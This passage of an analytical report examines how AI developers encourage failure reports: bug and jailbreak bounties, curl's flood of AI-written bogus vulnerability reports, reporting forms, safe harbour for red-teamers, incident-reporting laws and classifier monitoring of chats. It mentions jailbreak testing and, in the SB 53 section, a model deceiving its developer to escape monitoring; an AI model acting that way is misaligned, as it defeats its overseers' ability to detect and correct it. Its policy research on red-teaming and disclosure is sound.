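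Payment is more likely to discourage failure reports from ordinary users. A parent who wants to protect other children may be happy to spend two minutes on a report, but an offer of 50 cents might insult them or make them wonder whether it is worth their time. A bounty for one kind of flaw could also make people less willing to report others. Someone who knows that a universal jailbreak can earn tens of thousands of dollars may resent giving away a narrower one that doesn't qualify. Neither effect has been measured for AI products.

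Paying for ratings could do more harm by changing who rates than by discouraging people who already do. Suppose 1% of users rate answers because they enjoy helping, and the developer starts paying a cent per rating. Even if half of those users stopped, the number of ratings could rise tenfold as others rated for money. Many of the new ratings would be random or come from software, and these would outnumber the ratings from people who had read the answer.

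### When reports cost almost nothing to write

A bounty rewards people for sending a report that turns out to be right, but someone has to check all the wrong ones too. If each report costs t to check, a share v of reports is valid, and the developer pays R for each valid one, then

cost per valid report = R + t/v.

Suppose a report takes four hours to check. If 15% of reports are valid, the developer spends about 27 hours on checking for each real flaw. If the share falls to 5%, it spends 80 hours. A larger reward could bring in more real flaws but still increase the checking time for each one, if it also lowered the share of valid reports.

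Language models have made invalid reports very quick to write. If someone uses a model to write plausible reports in five minutes each, and one report in 100 wins $500, the expected payment is $5 per report, or $60 an hour. That is 12 times what the honest tester could expect in the contest at the start of this section. Checking the 100 reports would take 400 hours, at four hours each.

The program curl, which is free and transfers data over the internet, has billions of installations, and its maintainers received many reports like this. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an AI-written report about a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, announced the end of its bounty in January 2026. The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, but soon decided that this was a mistake. It returned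 to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the payments (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

The invented reports largely stopped, but the total number of reports rose. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double that of earlier years. The share that described real vulnerabilities had returned to about 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024. Nearly all the reports now showed signs of AI assistance, and most were very good.

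Ending the bounty may partly explain the drop in bad reports, since people hoping for quick payments had no reason to stay. But AI tools were improving rapidly at the same time, and Stenberg heard of the same trend from other projects, including Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, pays bounties. His poll was informal, but it suggests that better tools explain much of the improvement. The surge of unpaid reports also shows that a project can attract plenty of contributions without a bounty once flaws become easy enough to find and describe.

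In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, contributing took so much less effort that many more people volunteered. The shortage was now of people to assess the reports and repair the flaws. Better reports can take longer to assess, because a reviewer can dismiss nonsense in minutes but may need hours or days to decide whether a real bug is also a security risk. Few of the people who report flaws help to repair them, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 11 April 2026, so the most tedious work is left to others.

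curl's maintainers took the whole of July off from vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in a post collected with *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called it possibly their best decision in a long while. By October they were again receiving about ten reports a day during one especially busy week, as Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October 2026. They decided to handle minor flaws in public, where anyone could help, and keep only serious ones private. More than 90% of recent years' submissions had quickly proved to be below the "high" severity level, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

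Even well-intentioned free reports can create a lot of work. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl a single email with 45 suspected vulnerabilities in November 2026. The maintainers, who had asked to join the service, confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs at all. Stenberg wrote that the remaining report had the problem backwards, and that following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

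Other programmes have cut back. Google began requiring stronger proof for its open-source software bounty because AI-written reports often invented ways to trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that Google also temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through the programme. The flood of AI-written reports is a plausible but unconfirmed reason for the pause. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for several open-source projects, suspended its payments. Node.js, one of those projects, still accepts reports but can no longer pay for them, InfoWorld reported.

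Google has also changed what it pays for. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), it cut its standard rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser because AI tools had made detailed but unimportant reports easy to produce. It also raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million. It still expected to pay out more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million of 2025. Shifting the rewards makes sense if software can find easy flaws at almost no cost, because paying for those flaws mostly brings in more reports to check.

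A refundable deposit would deter bad reports more directly. If the person sending AI-written reports lost $20 for each invalid one, the expected gain of $5 per report would become a loss of about $15. But few parents would risk $20 to tell a company that its chatbot had given the wrong dose. Any charge large enough to stop mass submissions would also discourage people who find failures by chance, who have the least to gain from reporting them.

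These problems may be smaller for jailbreaks than for software bugs. Curl's maintainers have to work out whether a reported bug matters in practice, whereas an AI developer can run a submitted jailbreak automatically and see whether the model answers. An expert still has to grade the answer, though.

### OpenAI's higher pay for security flaws

Unlike curl, OpenAI increased its rewards. On 2 November 2026 it announced much larger payments in its security bounty, with bonuses for the kinds of report it most wants. The programme covers software flaws, such as one that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account, but not jailbreaks. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, OpenAI has asked people to report safety flaws in its models separately since it launched the bounty in 2023.

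The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, Pogorelec reported. A critical flaw in a main product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000. The highest total comes from multiplying the exceptional reward by three bonuses, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains:

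$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

The 1.30 is for a flaw in a priority target, such as a recently launched feature. One 1.15 is for a high-quality report and the other is for a researcher in the top loyalty tier. The total is an illustration, not a sum OpenAI has paid, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. In another of OpenAI's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure is the new $30,000 maximum with the same three bonuses applied, so a newcomer who found the flaw in an older feature would get considerably less.

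The 15% quality bonus rewards a reliable demonstration of the flaw, which helps engineers isolate the bug and test a repair. It should improve reports of real flaws, but it does little to deter invented reports, because they earn nothing with or without the bonus. The larger base rewards also make a lucky guess more valuable. OpenAI has not presented the change as a response to AI-written reports.

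The evidence on the loyalty bonus is mixed. Maillart and colleagues found that researchers tend to run out of things to find in a programme, which is a reason to spend the money on newcomers. But Google's existing researchers found more of the most valuable bugs after its rewards went up, so experienced people can still respond to pay. OpenAI's staff also have reason to read a report sooner when the researcher has a good record, which becomes more useful as the number of reports grows.

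The priority bonus has better support, because new features have had the least testing and Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing researchers' attention to major changes, temporarily raising rewards if necessary. OpenAI also promised to apply the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for, and to make up the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days. This gives researchers less reason to delay reporting a flaw in the hope of a higher reward.

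### What a larger reward can buy

A larger reward can persuade skilled researchers to spend more time searching, write more careful reports and focus on the flaws that most worry a developer. The evidence comes almost entirely from software security, where a flaw usually has a definite location and engineers can tell when they have fixed it. There are no comparable figures for jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI have raised their rewards, but they also changed their models, safeguards and rules, so comparing results from before and after can't isolate the effect of the extra money. Google's results also date from 2024, before AI tools transformed the search for bugs.

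The basic incentive probably carries over to AI. A professional who can earn more by attacking an AI agent than a web browser has a reason to switch, whether the flaw is in the code or in the model's behaviour. But doubling a jailbreak reward may not produce many more jailbreaks. If only 20 people in the world could break a particular safeguard and most were already trying, the higher reward would mainly increase their earnings.

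Payment is less effective for flaws that users find by chance. It can't help a parent notice that the model gave a wrong dose, and a reward large enough to attract attention would also attract false reports. Rewards for reporting also don't fund repairs. A developer with $100,000 to spend and a backlog of 2,000 unread reports would improve its model's safety more by hiring someone to read them than by offering a larger reward for the next one.

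## Making reports easier, safer or compulsory

Developers can also encourage reports without paying for each one, by making them quicker to send or by promising not to punish people who test their models. Governments can make some reports compulsory, though the main AI laws place that duty on developers, not users.

### One form for several developers

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 AI companies had no public channel for reporting security flaws. Companies with a channel often excluded the failures that ordinary users meet. Only one of the seven policies that mentioned invented facts accepted reports of them, and only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted those. A parent who noticed a wrong painkiller dose could probably still press a thumbs-down button, but someone who had tested a model on 200 medicines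 would need a better way to submit the results.

Several channels can also cause confusion. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lists one email address for jailbreaks and other safety problems, while its bounty policy of May 2026 lists another. A survey by Longpre and colleagues found similar confusion among researchers, and they designed FLARE-AI to simplify reporting.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form, designed with advice from experts at 32 organisations. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

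- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form stops and directs the sender to the proper authorities, because possessing or submitting such evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions appear next. A parent who noticed the wrong dose in time would answer no to all three and skip the questions about attackers.

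FLARE-AI requires only six fields: an identifier for the sender, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the likely impact and the time. A researcher with more to report can fill in up to 30. The sender can then download the report or choose developers, security agencies and incident databases to receive it. FLARE-AI sends each recipient a version its software can read and sort.

OpenAI's bounty form has four compulsory fields and Anthropic's security form has five, so six is not unusually few. A single report saves work when the same flaw affects several companies, because separate reports to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would require filling in at least 17 fields, many with the same information.

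Sending one report to several companies also increases the benefit of reporting. In the earlier example of three chatbots with the same flaw, a shared report could protect all 200 million users instead of at most half, for about the same effort. That should appeal to anyone who reports out of concern for strangers.

Nobody has yet published a measurement of whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. They asked security researchers to report real flaws through early versions, which exposed problems such as ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options. But security researchers are used to such forms, and a chatbot user who hasn't found the thumbs-down menu is unlikely to find a separate website. FLARE-AI will probably help researchers more than parents unless developers link to it from their products.

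Sending reports to several companies could also increase the staff time wasted on bad ones. If an invalid report takes four hours to check and goes to five companies, it wastes 20 hours of staff time. Programmes that already receive large numbers of AI-written reports have good reason to worry about this.

### Coordinating the repair

Software companies have decades of experience with coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and the two agree when to publish it. If many products share a flaw, a neutral organisation such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all the vendors. Coordinated flaw disclosure extends this practice to AI and covers harmful or biased answers as well as security weaknesses.

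AI models make the process harder. A model may give the wrong dose on some attempts and the right one on others, whereas a conventional program either has a particular bug or doesn't. The developer can also change a model on its website without users noticing, so a second company that receives the report may not be able to confirm what the first one saw.

Longpre and colleagues describe a more formal process that organisers tested at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference. Participants received a description of what the model was supposed to do, prepared statistically valid reports, and could take disputes to an independent panel. Such a report gives a developer much more information than a single bad answer. For example, if the model gives a wrong dose in eight of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 19% to 64%.

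That standard is reasonable for a researcher but not for a parent. Having to ask the question 20 times could turn a two-minute report into a 12-minute one. The developer can repeat the question automatically, so it makes more sense to ask the parent only for the original conversation.

In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks people who find a security flaw in several AI services to report it separately to each company, and promises never to restrict such reports. The policy is less restrictive than the confidentiality agreement in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, but the finder still has to coordinate the reports.

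### Protection for people who test without permission

Making the reporting form easier to use won't help a researcher who fears losing their account. Developers' terms usually forbid attempts to get harmful answers, and a jailbreak report is evidence that the sender made such an attempt.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to suspend or sue people who test their systems in good faith. It reports that researchers had lost access to their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its pictures copied existing work. Such suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

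The legal risk comes partly from two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Companies have used such laws against security researchers. The closest AI example in the proposal is a copyright case in which OpenAI alleged that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence. For most testers, losing an account seems a more immediate danger than a lawsuit.

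According to the proposal, these risks lead some researchers to study tamer problems or share their findings only with close contacts. The evidence is informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They leave out people who gave up on the research altogether, so we can't tell from them how many reports fear has prevented.

Under the proposal's legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and would waive any terms of service that forbid their tests. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also offer an appeal and reinstate accounts suspended by mistake.

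Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what they did, judged afterwards. Someone who used a jailbreak to plan a fraud would have broken the rules and would get no protection.

This answer works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine the evidence later and a company's promise can't prevent criminal charges. It is weaker for accounts, because an attacker who has already obtained dangerous instructions will keep them whatever a later review decides.

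The proposal therefore offers two ways to protect accounts. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or the developer could keep suspending suspicious accounts but offer a transparent appeal. Suppose the developer suspends 1,000 accounts a month for seeking weapons advice, and ten belong to researchers. Exempting everyone who claimed to be a researcher could let the other 990 keep seeking that advice. An appeal would restore the ten accounts without giving the rest any access while they waited. However, the researchers would lose some time and the developer would have to pay reviewers.

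### What developers promise in 2026

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers, and many companies offered none. In Piao and colleagues' sample of 264 companies, safe harbour clauses appeared in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that didn't. Only about a fifth of the companies had such a clause, and some of the clauses may cover only conventional security research.

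In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Someone testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice, for example, may not be looking for a security flaw.

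HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. It explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service, and to support them if somebody else makes a legal claim against them. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company shouldn't decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and can't withdraw protection retroactively.

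Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, although its older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes.

OpenAI's terms are broader than Anthropic's. In November 2025, OpenAI promised safe harbour on its bounty page for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy". A tester could therefore be protected when reporting a jailbreak, even though the programme wouldn't pay for it. OpenAI had extended safe harbour to model safety research after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. In June 2026, its disclosure page still directed researchers to the bounty page for the detailed rules.

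Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort "in our sole determination". Longpre and colleagues criticised similar wording in 2024 because it lets the company judge its own critics. The policy puts jailbreaks outside the programme, although it invites people to report them by email, so an uninvited tester who finds one can't be sure the promise applies. The safe harbour clause also doesn't mention account suspensions.

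No study has measured how many extra reports a safe harbour produces. A safe harbour is most likely to matter to skilled testers outside the private bounties.

### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

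The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities sooner, within 24 hours according to California Assembly staff's analysis of the bill.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". For high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, Article 73 will generally require reports to national authorities within 15 days, or within ten days if someone has died, once the rules for those systems apply.

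The laws also differ in how serious a harm must be to count. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain kinds of danger, with a threshold of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. That definition would almost certainly exclude the poisoning of a child by a wrong painkiller dose. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, so the same poisoning could qualify.

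In California, anyone can confidentially report a critical safety incident to the state through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Somebody harmed by a chatbot could easily supply the date and description, but explaining why the incident qualifies requires some knowledge of the law, and an outsider may have no way to find out whether internal use was involved.

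Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone who believes a company has broken the Act complain to a national authority. This right is broader than California's in one respect, because the complaint need not involve a catastrophe. But a wrong answer from a model isn't automatically a breach of the Act.

Reporting an incident to the state won't necessarily warn other users. CalMatters (2025) reported that California exempts incident reports from public records requests, and that companies may have trade secrets removed even from the copies legislators see. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary. LawAI notes that the law doesn't make clear what will happen after a report and doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

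### Harm the developer can't see

All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Suppose a chatbot's advice puts a child in hospital on 1 March, the parents report it on 1 June and the developer confirms the connection on 10 June. If the 15-day period starts when the developer confirms the connection, the report is due on 25 June, 116 days after the harm. The report may never be due if the parents don't connect the harm to the chatbot.

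A legal duty to report works better for events inside the company. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to a copy of the law published by Sidley. Customers could not report those risks. A developer can also detect the theft of its model, but it can't see a parent measuring out medicine in a kitchen, and it knows little about how people use models they have downloaded to their own computers.

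A duty to report known harms can discourage a company from looking for them. If each confirmed report brings paperwork and possible penalties, a developer has less reason to make its report button easy to find and a reason to investigate serious complaints slowly. There is no evidence that developers have done this in response to the new laws, but a regulator could reduce the incentive by requiring an accessible reporting channel and checking how quickly staff read reports.

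Reporting directly to a regulator also helps, because one that has heard from ten families can ask the developer what it knew. But those families must still recognise the harm and choose to report it. The law can compel a developer to pass on information about a problem only after somebody has noticed it, and when the harm happens outside the company, that person will often be a user.

### Software that reads conversations

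Developers could use software to search conversations for failures without waiting for reports. They already do this for some kinds of misuse. Anthropic, for example, lists classifiers among the methods it uses to monitor its models after release.

Software is good at finding things that are visible in the text, such as requests for weapons advice, repeated jailbreak attempts, or a sudden rise in answers that switch language halfway through. It can also find complaints that users make in the chat but never send as feedback. If ChatGPT had reliably passed on such complaints, Allan Brooks's messages might have reached OpenAI as he intended.

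A wrong dose stated confidently is harder to detect. Another language model may make the same mistake. A developer with a reliable reference for doses would do better to check the answer before the parent sees it. Software also can't check the packet in the parent's hand or detect that the child became ill the next day.

Another problem is that even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose people have ten million conversations a day and 100 of them contain a dangerous dose. A program that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would find 90 real errors and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Checking every alarm for two minutes would take about 336 hours a day.

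Those false alarms would also reduce privacy, because staff would read some 10,000 conversations a day that contained no such error, many of them about sick children or other personal matters. People who flag a conversation have at least chosen to share it, while those whose conversations a program selects may not know that anybody has read them. If they suspect it, they may leave out details the model needs to give a safe answer.

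The developer could limit this by having software count and summarise conversations without showing them to staff, and by deleting the results quickly. But engineers usually need to see an actual conversation to reproduce a fault. A summary that mentions "incorrect medical advice" would leave out which medicine was involved and what the child weighed.

Automated analysis works much better once a user has reported something specific. Suppose a parent reports the wrong dose, and the developer searches only the past month's 5,000 conversations about giving that medicine to children. If 1,000 of them contain the same error, a program with the accuracy assumed above would find 900 of them and raise about four false alarms. Staff would have far fewer private conversations to read, and the developer would know roughly how many people had received the wrong dose. It could then warn the other parents,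 most of whom would not know the dose was wrong.

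## Recognition, payment in kind and what unpaid contributors are owed

A developer may never thank the parent who reported that its model gave the wrong painkiller dose, even if it corrects the error and warns other families. Cash bounties mostly go to people who look for flaws on purpose. Developers have also tried prizes, free use of their models and symbolic awards, but in 2026 these mainly go to business customers and researchers.

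### Rewards other than cash

Under the rules of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), adults could enter during December 2022 by describing harmful or untruthful answers through ChatGPT's feedback form. Up to 20 people could each win $500 in credits for OpenAI's API, the interface programmers use to build products on its models. Three employees judged the entries on what they revealed about harm in ordinary use, how novel they were, and whether they suggested ways to hear from more people.

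A report of a wrong dose would have fit the first criterion well. But the credits couldn't be exchanged for cash, so a parent who didn't write software would have had little use for them. The prizes totaled at most $10,000, while OpenAI now offers up to $100,000, before bonuses, for a single exceptional security flaw. According to Science Gateways' *OpenAI Preparedness Challenge*, a later contest offered $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten entries, but it asked for work on catastrophic risks.

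OpenAI's main non-cash reward is now free usage for organisations that share their API data. The offer began in December 2024 and was due to end in April 2025, but OpenAI's *Good News! Extended* announced that it would continue. Eligible organisations get up to a million free tokens (short pieces of text) a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts in the two lowest usage tiers. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* also lists seven free test runs a week and a discount on some customised models.

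This reward depends on how much text an organisation shares, not on whether the text reveals a flaw. The same page describes a thumbs-down button for programmers who try out models, but mentions no reward for pressing it. The organisation also gets the free usage even if other people wrote the text. If a pharmacy built a chatbot on OpenAI's API and shared the conversations, parents' questions about doses would earn the pharmacy free usage. The pharmacy would only have to confirm that it had permission to share them.

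Three other programmes offer rewards, but none of them rewards people for rating or flagging a consumer chatbot's answers. OpenAI's *Tokens of Appreciation Program 2026* (2026) gives symbolic awards to API customers who have used at least 100 billion tokens. Researchers can apply to OpenAI for up to $1,000 in credits. Testers in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty get free access to a model and may say publicly that they took part, but not what they found.

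### What recognition does for unpaid contributors

Recognition costs much less than cash, and researchers have tested it on other volunteers. *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities* (Chen, Harper and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment on MovieLens, a free site that recommends films based on users' ratings. The researchers randomly divided 398 users into three groups and sent each group a different email newsletter. One newsletter compared the number of films a user had rated with the median for users who had joined at about the same time. The control newsletter covered only the user's own ratings.

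Over the next month, users below the median went from 4.2 ratings a month to 26.4, a rise of 530%. Users above the median went from 50.0 to 19.0, a fall of 62%. The rise was significantly different from the change among similar users in the control group, but the fall was not, so Chen and colleagues did not show that the comparison discouraged more active users.

The effect on the site as a whole was much smaller than 530%. Across everyone who received the comparison, the average stayed at about 19 ratings a month, while in the control group it fell from 18.1 to 12.2. The newsletter seems to have prevented a decline and spread the work more evenly.

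A third newsletter told people whether they got more or less out of the site than the average user. Those above average made 94% of the recipients' additions to the film database, a dull job that mostly helps others, while the rest made almost none. But those above average still averaged only 1.5 additions each, compared with 2.0 in the control group. The message may have discouraged the others from contributing rather than made these users more generous.

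A chatbot developer couldn't easily copy the comparison with the median. Most users have probably never sent a failure report, so the median would be zero and they would read that they had already done their share. A higher target might lead people to flag harmless answers to catch up. MovieLens users also get better recommendations when they rate more films, while the parent gains almost nothing from a report. And the volunteers in the experiment were already keen. They had rated an average of 495 films, compared with 113 across the site.

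Telling people that their contribution is unusual may suit a report button better. *Using Social Psychology to Motivate Contributions to Online Communities* (Beenen, Ling and colleagues, 2004) describes two experiments with members of a film recommendation site. In one, the researchers reminded members that their contributions were unique. In the other, they set members individual or group goals. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, people contributed more when reminded of their uniqueness and when given specific, challenging goals.

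For a wrong dose, the developer might similarly tell users that few people check the packet, so a report from someone who has is especially useful. That would also make users less likely to assume that somebody else will report it. A message that nobody else has reported the fault would be stronger, but the developer often can't know this until staff have compared the reports. Monthly reporting goals are less suitable, because a parent can't choose how many dangerous answers they come across.

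The best evidence for symbolic awards comes from an experiment with 4,007 new editors of the German-language Wikipedia, reported in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017). Each month for 11 months, 150 randomly chosen newcomers received a picture of an edelweiss on their discussion page, and their usernames appeared on a public list of winners. In the following month, 42% of the winners were active, compared with 35% of the control group, and 36% edited articles, compared with 32%. Winners remained more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters.

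The award had no cash value and couldn't help anyone's career, since most editors use pseudonyms. But it took work to run, because software and then a person had to screen out vandals and advertisers, which left about 370 newcomers a month as candidates. A difference of seven percentage points among 150 winners means about ten extra active editors per round.

Developers could send a similar award to people whose first report turned out to be right. Gallus distinguishes awards given afterwards from rewards promised in advance, and this matters here because people have no reason to invent a report for an award they don't expect. That advantage would shrink once people came to expect the award. The award would also do more for people who test models regularly than for the parent, who may never notice another dangerous answer. Chatbot users also have no public page on which to display it.

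### Whether users have a claim to payment

Some economists and technologists think recognition isn't enough. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) object that the data economy treats users' data as free. They argue that this weakens users' incentives and distributes the gains unequally, and that dominant companies, as the main buyers of data, benefit from keeping it free. Lanier and Weyl, who co-wrote the paper, add that paying for data could provide income and meaning where traditional jobs disappear.

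Applied to chatbot feedback, the argument has three premises:

- Users' reports create value.
- The developer captures much of that value.
- People who create value for a firm are owed a share of it.

Feedback as a whole clearly has value, but it is much harder to say what one person's contribution is worth. Suppose ten parents independently report that a model gave the wrong dose, and any one report would have been enough to get the error fixed. Removing one parent's report would change nothing, so by that measure each report is worth zero, even though the ten together led to the fix. Dividing the value equally would give each parent a tenth, while a bounty would usually pay only the first to report. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar problem with creative work, where the effects are spread across many people and are hard to trace.

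*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates that the text used to train many recent models would have cost more than $10 billion in labour. The figure is striking for writers, but it is of little use in valuing feedback such as a thumbs-down.

The second premise fits ordinary ratings better than it fits many safety reports. A rating that makes a chatbot more pleasant helps the developer sell subscriptions, while many safety reports protect bystanders who pay the developer nothing. A safety report may help the developer avoid a lawsuit or a scandal, but the developer probably captures a smaller share of its value than it does with an ordinary rating.

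The third premise is too broad. A passer-by who tells a restaurant that it has a gas leak may save the owner a lot of money, but few people would say the owner owes them a wage. The premise is more convincing when a firm asks for the work, depends on it and would otherwise have to pay somebody to do it. Ratings often meet those conditions, since developers also hire people to compare answers. A jailbreak tester who spends 40 hours on a developer's questions meets them even more clearly. The parent, who noticed a mistake while looking after a child, hardly meets them.

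Contributors benefit from a safer model and free access to the chatbot, but users who never report anything get the same benefits, so neither can count as payment for reporting.

A stronger objection is that a single rating is worth very little. At £9 an hour, the rate Cooper and Zafiroglu paid some of their survey respondents, a two-second rating would earn half a penny, and processing the payment could easily cost more than that. But 100 million ratings would come to £500,000, so the objection applies to paying individuals, not to sharing the money in some other way.

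Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that organisations negotiate with AI companies on behalf of large groups. They focus mainly on journalists, researchers and artists, but also include the records that chatbot users create. They argue that companies get valuable data through billions of exchanges that each seem too small to bargain over.

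Group bargaining has produced payments elsewhere. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) found that only seven of 24 major data deals paid the people who created the material. Reddit's users got nothing from Reddit's deal. Journalists at Le Monde, who had a union, secured 25% of the revenue from theirs. Chatbot users would find this harder to copy because they don't know each other, can't easily withhold their work together, and mostly wouldn't notice if others stopped pressing thumbs-down.

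Payment could also attract false reports, as it has in software security. A shared fund would mostly avoid this if its size didn't depend on the number of reports. The £500,000 could, for instance, pay people to read failure reports, which would help the next parent more than half a penny would.

The data-as-labour argument therefore supports paying people for sustained testing a developer has asked for, and perhaps returning some of the value of ratings to users as a group, but it gives the parent little claim to a fee.

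### What contributors have agreed to

A developer can also reply that contributors accepted terms under which it owes them nothing. Those terms differ in how the company gets permission to use what people send and how long that permission lasts.

| Contribution | How the company gets permission | What it may do with the material |
|---|---|---|
| Rating an answer in Claude | The user presses a thumb | Store the whole conversation for up to five years and train on it |
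| Sending feedback on Gemini | The user submits it | Have staff review the conversation, and keep reviewed material for up to three years |
| Sharing API data with OpenAI | The account owner turns sharing on | Evaluate and train models; the owner can stop sharing at any time |
| Entering OpenAI's 2022 contest | The entrant submits feedback | Use, distribute and adapt it for business purposes, permanently and irrevocably |
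| Testing for Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | The tester joins the programme | Use, store, share and publish it indefinitely for safety research, model development and related purposes |

The bounty's terms add that Anthropic may do all this "without further obligation to Participant". The clause covers everything testers submit to the company's products as part of the programme, so it appears to include failed attempts as well as successful jailbreaks. Failed attempts can still help a classifier learn what an attack looks like. A tester could therefore spend 40 hours helping to improve the safeguards, earn nothing and have no right to know how Anthropic used the work.

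Anthropic has a good reason to keep jailbreaks for a long time, since an old one may work again on a new model. But this doesn't exempt the company from further obligations to testers. It could keep the material indefinitely and still tell them when their work had led to a repair.

Testers at least apply to join and sign an agreement. Consent is weaker when it comes from a default setting, because people who leave the setting alone may agree with it or never have seen it. OpenAI avoids this problem with its business customers, who must opt in before it uses their inputs and outputs to improve its models. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* cites WildChat and OpenAssistant Conversations, two collections whose contributors knew in advance that their chats would become training data.

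A thumbs-down falls somewhere between a default and an informed choice. The user presses the button deliberately and can avoid the terms by not pressing it. But a parent who presses it to report a wrong medicine dose also lets the company keep a conversation about a sick child. A fairer form would ask separately whether staff may read the conversation to fix the fault and whether the company may train on it. *Public AI Data Flywheel* proposes a publicly run service with a similar separation, where using the service contributes only aggregate data unless people choose to let vetted researchers see their chats.

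Some people have little power to refuse. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) quotes an employee who felt unable to stop the company from training AI on its workers' code. Similarly, an employee whose firm shares API data with OpenAI may have had no part in the decision. Agreement to the terms may meet the legal requirements, but it doesn't show the exchange was fair.

### Acknowledgement, answers and a say in priorities

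A passer-by who reports a gas leak at a restaurant wouldn't expect a fee, but would expect the restaurant to listen and turn off the gas. A developer that invites reports has a similar duty to read them, and it can meet its other duties to contributors fairly cheaply.

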